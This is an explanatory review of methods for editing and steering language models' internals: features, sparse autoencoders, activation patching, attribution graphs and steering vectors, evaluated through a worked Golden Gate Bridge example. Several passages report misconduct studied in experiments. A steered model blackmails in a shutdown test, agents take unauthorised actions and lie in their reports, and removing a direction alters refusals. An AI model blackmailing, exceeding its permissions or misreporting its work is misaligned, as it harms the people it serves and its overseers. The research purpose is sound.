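# Editing the internals of AI models to control their behaviour: what works now and what is feasible by the late 2020s

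## What it means to edit a model's internals, and how to judge whether it worked

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. As the model processes text, it also computes numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Editing a model's internals means changing some of its weights or activations to change its behaviour, such as getting it to correct a wrong answer or to say it doesn't know instead of inventing a source.

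The idea of editing a model's internals grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that most reviews still treat the field as purely observational, as it was at first, and leave open how to use its findings to build better models. Developers ordinarily change a model's behaviour by prompting it (putting instructions in the text it receives) or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). Neither method requires knowledge of the internals, so to be worth using, an edit has to offer something that they do not.

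### From a prompt to the next word

Suppose a model continues the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "Nevada", and the people who run the model want "California". The fault is invented and the account of its causes is simplified, but the parts it describes are those of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. If h is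 the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at the end is therefore the starting vector plus every update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can therefore edit the model by adding their own vector to the stream, which reaches later layers the same way as the updates from the network's own blocks.

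An attention block has several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a matching score with that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a blend of the information it copies from those positions in those proportions. Separate sets of weights determine which positions a head copies from and what it copies. In the example, heads at "Bridge" bring in information from "Golden" and "Gate".

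An MLP works within a single position. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In the basic version, neuron j has a vector of input weights, k_j, and a vector of output weights, v_j. The network takes the dot product of k_j with the stream (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results), applies a nonlinear function σ, which in the simplest case replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds that multiple of v_j to the stream:

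MLP(h) = Σ_j σ(k_j · h) v_j

So each neuron detects one pattern and writes another. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the Golden Gate Bridge illustrates how attention heads and MLPs divide the work. Once a head has gathered "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" at one position, an MLP combines them into the concept of that bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that MLPs often retrieve stored facts as well, so a later MLP may add that the bridge is in California.

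Other heads carry the state to the last word of the prompt, "of". There the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the faulty model, "Nevada" gets the highest probability. An MLP may have stored the wrong state, or a head may have fetched information from the wrong place, and the two faults need different repairs.

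### Features, superposition and the tools for finding directions

An editor needs a unit to work on. A single neuron would be convenient, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so turning one down to get rid of "Nevada" might also disturb French verbs. Researchers mostly work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that stands for a recognisable concept, and an activation is then approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

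h ≈ x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. At the word "Bridge", the stream might contain a lot of "Golden Gate Bridge", some "landmark" and a little "grammatical subject".

Networks seem to hold far more features than they have neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept more than two, no longer all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Features packed in this way interfere, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But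 rare features seldom occur together, and the nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference, so the benefit of the extra features outweighs the interference.

Overlap between directions complicates editing. If the directions for "California" and "wine" each have length one and their dot product is 0.1, adding ten units of "California" also raises the reading for "wine" by one. Filtering that removes this interference at the strengths the network normally produces may fail at the strengths an editor uses.

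Describing features as directions is also only an approximation. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they list evidence that models represent some concepts as curved surfaces or across several interacting subspaces. A direction that lets an editor control the concept "California" may not be the only place where the model represents it.

A probe is one of two common tools for finding directions, and it needs labelled examples. For instance, a researcher collects prompts about places in California and places in Nevada, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier computes w · h + b, where h is the activation vector and w is the direction it has found. Because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost any labels, a careful researcher also trains one on randomly assigned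 labels and reports how much better the one trained on the true labels does.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in a large dictionary. A person or another language model then has to read the texts that activate each entry and name it. The dictionary may also lack the feature an editor wants. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that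 even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Three places to intervene

An editor can steer a model by changing its activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the model reverts as soon as the editor stops. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, point out that prompting offers no way to strengthen or weaken a behaviour by degrees, and that fine-tuning requires more training and new weights. Steering is adjustable and needs no new weights. It also doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, which models do less reliably as a conversation gets longer. However, steering can also change answers it wasn't meant to affect. In the bridge example, adding "California" to the stream would correct the faulty answer, but it would also push the model towards placing Las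 Vegas in California, unless the edit switches on only when the text is about the bridge. Anthropic deliberately produced a similar effect by amplifying the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a version of Claude, which then, as Amodei recounts, brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Changing selected weights after training could avoid that problem. If one MLP supplies "Nevada" when the stream contains "Golden Gate Bridge", an editor can try to change only that association. Every copy of the model file then includes the correction. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can delete a system prompt or an output filter but would have to retrain or re-edit the model to undo a change in the weights. Fine-tuning also changes weights, but the training algorithm determines which ones, and the effects can be shallow. Barez and colleagues cite arguments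 that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a capability without removing it, and that later training on an unrelated task can bring the capability back.

Steering and weight editing can overlap. Many MLPs add a constant vector to their output, and adding a fixed steering vector to that constant steers the model by changing its weights.

The last place to intervene is the training process. Developers can filter the data, or use measurements of the model's internals to decide which examples and updates to allow. Ordinary fine-tuning scores only outputs, so a model that has learned where the bridge is can get the same score as one that has memorised a single sentence about it. A training signal taken from the activations might distinguish the two. Intervening early could also prevent an unwanted capability from forming, so that it doesn't have to be suppressed later. This approach needs the most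 resources of the three, including a training pipeline, a large dataset and a lot of computing power, and a mistake may mean training again.

### Seven tests for an edit

The same tests apply wherever the edit takes place. The table states them for the bridge.

| Test | What an evaluator would check |
| --- | --- |
| Target behaviour | The original prompt now yields "California" |
| Side effects | "Las Vegas is in the state of" still yields "Nevada"; arithmetic, fluency and refusals of dangerous requests stay as they were |
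| New inputs | A reworded question, or the same question in Spanish, also yields "California" |
| Predictability | The editor can state beforehand what a weaker or stronger version of the edit will do |
| Durability | The correction survives a long conversation, later fine-tuning and later edits |
| Cost | The examples, computing power, expert time and any slowing of responses are affordable |
| Comparison | A line in the prompt, or a short fine-tuning run, does not do the job as well |

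The top three rows are close to the standard criteria for editing facts, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists as reliability, locality and generalizability. Weak versions of these tests are easy to pass. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a test of portability, meaning whether the model can reason with the new fact. The repaired model should answer "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state where the bridge stands. The same paper warns against a common testing shortcut called teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks its prediction of each next token. If the right answer were "San Francisco", the model would be given "San" and would only have to supply "Francisco". Users don't supply part of the answer, so the shortcut makes edits look more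 usable than they are.

Side effects are harder to test because no test can cover everything an edit might change. Yang and colleagues run the same prompts through the original and the steered model and measure the difference in scores for fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, among others. They also have a judge give each response zero, one or two points each for expressing the intended concept, relevance to the question and fluency, then take the harmonic mean as a summary score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the summary zero, so a model that answers every question with fluent praise of California scores zero on questions about other subjects. The summary leaves out mathematics and safety, however, so a high score does not rule out side effects.

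Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. An intervention that moves the target by 0.6 and each of three controls by 0.1 scores 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The score's reliability depends on the choice of controls, because it leaves out side effects on any behaviour the evaluator didn't include.

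To judge how well an edit works on new inputs, it is useful to measure how much of the improvement carries over. Yang and colleagues divide the average gain on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the gain in English. Predictability deserves more attention than it gets. Researchers can measure it by writing down beforehand the effect they expect at several strengths and comparing it with what happens, and by rebuilding the edit from a different sample of examples to see whether the result is the same. If the result differs, a single success gives little reason to expect the next attempt to work.

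A steering vector affects the model only while it is being applied, whereas a change to the weights is durable only if it survives later training. Durability matters to a company about to publish its model's weights, but a researcher suppressing a behaviour for one afternoon's test can ignore it.

Comparison with other methods, such as prompting, most often decides whether an edit is worth having, and it has to be fair. The evaluator should use a good prompt and compare the methods at equal side effects, since almost any method can force a behaviour if side effects are ignored. The comparison should also include a push of the same size in a random direction, because a hard enough push in any direction will change what a model writes.

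### Why finding a feature is not an edit

Suppose a probe reads "Nevada" from the stream at "Bridge" with 99% accuracy. The seven tests cannot be applied yet, because no output has changed. The finding does not guarantee that an edit there would work. Later layers may not use the information, which can be left over from an earlier step. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with Nevada, such as talk of deserts. The model may also hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy changes nothing. Barez and colleagues stress that even a confirmed causal role does not automatically give reliable control.

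Observing a model's internals can be useful even without editing them. A probe that flags likely falsehoods can work as an alarm whether or not the model itself uses the direction the probe reads, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring and control as separate goals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges work useful if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability. The owners of the faulty model could meet that standard by tracing "Nevada" to a bad document and deleting the document from the next training set, without editing the current model.

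To edit the current model, they have to intervene in it, at first only to diagnose the behaviour. They can remove the suspected component's contribution and see whether "Nevada" stops being the model's top answer. They can also keep that component intact, replace the activations everywhere else with neutral ones, and see whether the model still answers "Nevada".

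## Finding the part of the model that causes a behaviour

Like the information a probe detects, a feature can be present every time a model produces a behaviour without helping to cause it. Turning down such a feature in the model that places the Golden Gate Bridge in Nevada would not correct the wrong answer, and might damage another behaviour that does depend on the feature.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often this happens in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each SAE feature's direction by the model's final matrix to list the tokens it favours. An input score measured whether those tokens activate the feature, and an output score measured whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write them. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and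 an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the last word it had read were "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Searching for the texts that activate a feature, the usual way to find one, therefore tends to find features that are poor places to edit.

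### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and checking what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. The component may never output zero in normal use, so many researchers instead use its average output over a large set of texts. If "Nevada" drops from the top of the list when researchers replace one MLP's output with its average, the answer depended on that MLP.

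The result doesn't show what the MLP contributed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a model completing "The Colosseum is in" has to keep track of several things: the text is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Ablating a component that handles any of these can spoil the answer.

Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because some networks contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A component that normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer would then appear to add only 3.

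Researchers use the same operation to test a whole circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a circuit C on a measure m, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers:

faithfulness = [m(C alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"C alone" means that every component outside the circuit outputs its average, and "nothing" means that every component in the model does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, so the ideal score is 0. If a circuit has high faithfulness but poor completeness, something outside it can also produce the behaviour, so editing the circuit alone would probably fail.

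### Patching between two runs

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one from a different prompt, which makes it a far more specific test than ablation. Here is how it would work for the bridge.

1. Run "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and save the activations. The model answers "Nevada".
2. Run "The Grand Ole Opry is in the state of", which the model correctly completes with "Tennessee".
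3. Run the Opry prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the landmark's last token, with the one saved from the bridge prompt.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Tennessee" towards "Nevada", then repeat for the next component.

Both prompts are in English and both ask for a state, so parts of the model that handle only those matters have nearly the same activations in both runs, and patching them does little. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the score of "Nevada" minus the score of "Tennessee" before the model converts scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it:

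recovery = (LD patched − LD Opry) / (LD bridge − LD Opry)

If LD is 4 on the bridge prompt, −4 on the Opry prompt and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

This patch shows that the MLP's output is sufficient to produce the fault in a run that lacked it. Patching the other way, from the Opry run into the bridge run, shows whether the output is necessary. The two results can differ. Suppose two MLPs each store "Nevada" and either one is enough to cause the fault. Copying one MLP's output into the Opry run produces the fault, but replacing one MLP's output in the bridge run doesn't remove it. If the model needs both MLPs to produce the fault, replacing either output removes it, but copying only one does nothing. An editor who has patched in only one direction may therefore correct just one of two MLPs that can each cause the fault, and see no change.

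The choice of the second prompt also matters. Some early studies made it by adding random noise to the words that name the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar subject, using OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. The MLPs around layer 16 stood out as the place where the model recalls facts when they used noise, but that peak was no longer prominent when they swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and recommend swapping.

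A patch can cause the same problem by putting an activation where it would never normally occur. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, measures how far each patched activation lies from the component's usual range. It marks a result as suspect if the activation is far outside that range and has a sizeable effect. These distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a sensible cut-off has to be based on ordinary runs of the same model.

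Patching can systematically identify the wrong component. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose examples contradict each other. Some attention heads register the conflict, and later heads resolve it. Patching clean activations into the early heads improves the answer because it removes the conflict before it reaches the later heads. This makes the early heads look like the ones that resolve it.

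Controls catch some of these errors. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens, and then with the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. It attributes the behaviour to the circuit only when the original patch has a larger effect than both controls.

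Patching every neuron this way would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. One backward pass estimates the effect of every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, even when the change is large, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known cases where it doesn't. The safest approach is to use attribution patching to find candidates and exact patching to test them.

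Even exact patching only shows where a signal takes effect, which may not be where the weights produce it. *Weight Patching* (2026) tries to find the weights that produce the signal directly. For stored facts, the place that patching identifies is not reliably the best place to edit, as a later section explains.

### Attribution graphs

Patching identifies parts of the model, but someone editing the model also wants to know how those parts connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps the connections in an attribution graph, using a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

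To trace an answer, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. They add a correction wherever the prediction misses, so that on this one prompt the substitute gives exactly the original output. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed at their original values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones, and the arrow from a source feature to a target has the weight

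A = a × w

where a is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection. If "Golden Gate Bridge" has an activation of 5 and connects to "say Nevada" with strength 0.4, it contributes 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph to the features with the most influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

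The remaining graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path computing the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the size estimate mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98. It looks as if the model added 9 + 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have led it to add 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph let researchers correctly predict which path would be disrupted, but not the new answer.

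Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablating the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the substitute model and the original still respond in similar directions, but the differences grow with each further layer. Someone editing an early layer therefore has more reason to check the final output.

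### Two features for "green"

In May 2026 Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested how well descriptions of features predict what the features do. Their post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) starts with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features in similar middle layers are active on the same token of that prompt. Both respond to green in text about coding and favour green-related tokens in the output. Inhibiting one, feature B, changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other, feature A, changes nothing.

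The two features affect different later features. Feature B connects to features for naming colours across languages and code, including one that promotes the word "green". Feature A connects to features for the hex codes that specify colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting feature A did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Someone who had picked feature A from its description to correct an answer about grass would have left that answer unchanged and made the model give wrong hex codes.

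Listing a feature's connections takes some care, since millions of features share the residual stream and many pairs are connected on paper but never active together. The researchers rank connections by a measure from *Circuit Tracing* called TWERA:

TWERA = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

V is the raw connection weight, and E is an average over many texts. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation, so even a large connection weight becomes zero if the two features are never active together.

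To test whether this helps in general, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates several times, with the features in different orders. The score is (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect.

| Information given to the ranking model | Normalised rank |
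| --- | --- |
| Texts that most activate the feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random ordering would average 0.5, so the usual descriptions, at 0.457, did little better than chance. With them, the correct feature ranked 2.8 out of five on average. Using downstream connections improved the score to 0.355 and the average rank to 2.4, but the ranking would still often put the wrong feature first. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The task was also easier than a real search, because each group was known to contain exactly one feature that worked.

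The same problem arises where a mistake would be more serious. The researchers examined several features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Amplifying only one of the features made it do so. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. A team that chose which feature to monitor or suppress by its label could easily have picked one of the others.

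Descriptions are good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but not for choosing the edit. With five candidates, inhibiting each in turn takes only five short runs, so the choice can be based on measured effects. Selecting by effect also helps on a larger scale. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues raised the score of SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 by discarding those with low output scores, which measure a feature's effect on the model's output. Prompting the model scored higher, at 1.075.

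### Neurons, features, heads and directions

An editor also has to choose what kind of unit to change.

| Unit | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | It is part of the model, so it needs no second network and has no reconstruction error | Its weaker activations mix several meanings |
| SAE or transcoder feature | It can isolate narrow concepts that no single neuron represents | It is an approximation, and retraining may not find it again |
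| Attention head | It controls what moves between positions, and there are far fewer heads than neurons | One head may do several unrelated jobs |
| Direction | Labelled examples are enough to find it, and it can cut across many neurons | It may only correlate with the behaviour |

These units overlap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a neuron as a special case of patching a direction, where the direction is the neuron's own axis. Attention heads are a suitable unit when the fault is in how a model fetches information. For instance, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses patching to find heads in models that process images and text, then steers those heads.

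Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features, even though many neurons respond to unrelated things. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Using each neuron's activation before that sum made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better gradient method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

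They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. From these they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing those of the sixth, labelled "state", did not, although its neurons had fitting descriptions and high attribution scores. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron, without a separate steering vector, switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

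Even in a small circuit, a neuron can have more than one meaning. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less interpretable at weaker ones. They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models they tested, these copies often accounted for about half of all feature activations. Three open transcoders contained copies of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition, and ablating the contributions of those copies cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

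The rest of a transcoder's dictionary is less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and only about 22,000 of the million features in one had a close match in the other. Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The study covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and provides little evidence about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs and include most of the strongest open models.

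Neurons are a sensible first choice for an edit because they are easy to test and exist in the model regardless of which feature dictionary someone trains. A learned feature is worth the extra work when no small set of neurons separates the target behaviour from similar ones.

### What a trace leaves out

SAEs and transcoders never copy a model perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest cross-layer transcoder for a small 18-layer model without corrections, its top predicted token matched the original model's on 50% of varied prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The figures are not comparable, because the first excludes prompts on which the model was very confident and the second comes from prompts for a particular set of tasks.

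In an attribution graph, error nodes represent whatever the transcoder doesn't capture. They feed into later features but are themselves unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

Reconstruction error can also make an edit look effective when it isn't. To change an SAE feature, an editor converts the activation into features, alters one and converts the result back. The conversion alone changes the activation, which may be enough to change the model's answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore measures the effect of an edit against a baseline in which the activation is converted into features and back with no feature altered.

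Attribution graphs have two further gaps. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head copied from one position and not another. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, and the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" without showing how the model singled out 1945. In July 2025, Anthropic added a method for explaining attention patterns. The graphs also show only active features by default, but some behaviours, such as whether a model answers or abstains, depend on a feature being suppressed. The section on hallucination covers that circuit.

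A more serious problem is that a substitute can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a tiny network that turns every number in a list into its absolute value, handling each entry separately. The transcoder's training data repeatedly included one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected that whole list and produced the right output in one step, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Someone editing the model who found this feature in a graph would be trying to change a mechanism that the original network doesn't have.

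*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure, again in a toy model whose workings are known. The cross-layer transcoder can replace the model's multi-step computation with one-step shortcuts that produce the same outputs. In the bridge example, a graph might show "Golden Gate Bridge" leading straight to "Nevada" and leave out an intermediate step where a correction would have worked. Olah found that training the transcoder to match the original model's outputs and also its response to small changes in input largely removed the false feature in his example. Until such training is shown to work on large models, the way to check a graph is to intervene in the original model.

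### Evidence to demand before editing

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that strong evidence for a circuit comes from several interventions whose results agree. For an editor, that means the following steps.

1. Define the behaviour as a number, such as the logit difference between "Nevada" and "California", and set some prompts aside for the end.
2. Patch large units first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then narrow down to blocks, heads, and neurons or features.
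3. Patch in both directions. Transplanting the component should produce the fault, and replacing it should remove the fault. If only one works, look for a duplicate or a missing partner.
4. Repeat the test with random components of the same kind and with activations from an unrelated prompt. For an SAE feature, include the baseline with no alteration.
5. Try the prompts set aside in step 1, including rewordings and other landmarks the model misplaces.
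6. Write down what a half-strength change should do to the answer and to the features downstream, then make the change and compare.

Some results suggest that the location is wrong even when the answer changes. The change may appear only at strengths that also make the text repetitive, as with "school school school", or editing a random component may work nearly as well. If the answer changes but the downstream features don't, the effect travels by a route that the trace missed. A feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary is also doubtful. If ablating a component removes "Nevada" but leaves the model unable to name the state of any landmark, the component handles locations in general, and the mistake about the bridge lies somewhere else.

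## Changing activations while the model runs

Once an editor has a direction or component that passes these checks, the quickest way to use it is to steer the model. A few lines of code change the residual stream at a chosen layer before it reaches the next one, so the editor can try dozens of versions in an afternoon.

### Building a steering vector

A common recipe is to subtract one average from another. The editor collects texts that show the behaviour and comparable texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and takes the difference:

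v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Suppose the stream had only three dimensions. If activations average (4, 5, 2) on passages about California and (1, 1, 2) on passages about Nevada, the difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third component of v is zero because the average in that dimension is the same for both sets of passages.

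Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share and keeps everything else. If the Californian passages came from travel brochures and the Nevadan ones from police reports, v would also contain the difference in tone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoided this by making the two sets almost identical. To build an honesty vector, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the system prompt gave a model a role and told it that it had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They took their direction from a linear classifier, but it was close to the difference of means at every layer.

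Other vectors need a much broader contrast. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's usual helpful character from the others it can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including poet, pirate and ghost, using five prompts per role. A second model checked how fully each answer took on the role. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the average activations for the fully played roles from the average for its ordinary answers.

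A direction that separates two sets of texts can still be useless for steering. *The Agent Knew* (2026) studies AI agents that take unauthorised actions and then lie about them in their reports. It trained a classifier to predict the lies from the agents' activations. Steering along the classifier's direction, or along a plain difference of means, either failed to reduce lying or destroyed the reports. Refitting the classifier on a different part of the data gave a direction almost perpendicular to the first (cosine similarity −0.02). Comparing vectors built from separate halves of the data is an easy way to catch this problem before steering.

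### Four operations on one activation

Take the activation h = (3, 1, 2) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of h onto v, which measures how much of the direction is present, is

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6

| Operation | Formula | Result | New projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 5v | h′ = h + a v, with a = 5 | (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 |
| Remove v | h′ = h − (h · v) v | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
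| Cap at 2 | h′ = h − max(h · v − 2, 0) v | (2.64, 0.52, 2) | 2 |

Addition gives every token the same push, whatever its activation was before. With a negative a, it pushes the other way.

Removal subtracts all of v that is present in the activation, leaving none. This is the ablation described in the previous section, applied to a direction. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction influenced whether models refuse requests. As with whole components, the amount of v may never be zero in normal use.

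Capping changes only activations whose projection exceeds a limit. If the cap were 3 instead of 2, h would not change. Replacing "max" with "min" in the formula turns the cap into a floor, which raises projections that are too low. A floor of 4 would change h to (3.84, 2.12, 2).

Clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it on features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The editor runs h through the SAE and stores the error, h minus the SAE's approximation. The editor then changes the value of one feature, z_f, to a number c, rebuilds the activation and adds the stored error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

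h′ = h + (c − z_f) d_f

where d_f is that feature's direction in the dictionary. So clamping is addition with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. If d_f is the v of the example and the SAE reads the feature at 2, clamping it to 7 adds 5v and gives (6, 5, 2) again. If the feature is already at 7, nothing changes. Because the editor adds the error back, the SAE's imperfect copying doesn't alter the activation, and any effect comes from the feature's direction. (Exchanging the coordinates of two concepts is a further operation, which the section on reasoning covers.)

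### Layer, position and strength

No formula gives the best layer, so researchers try many. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, one layer at a time. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26, and steering towards compassion around layer 29. Beyond layer 30, adding the compassion vector at a high fixed strength made the text incoherent. In the same model, Lu and colleagues got their best results by capping activations in layers 56 to 71 simultaneously. The right layer evidently depends on the vector, the operation and the model, so researchers who change any of these should search again.

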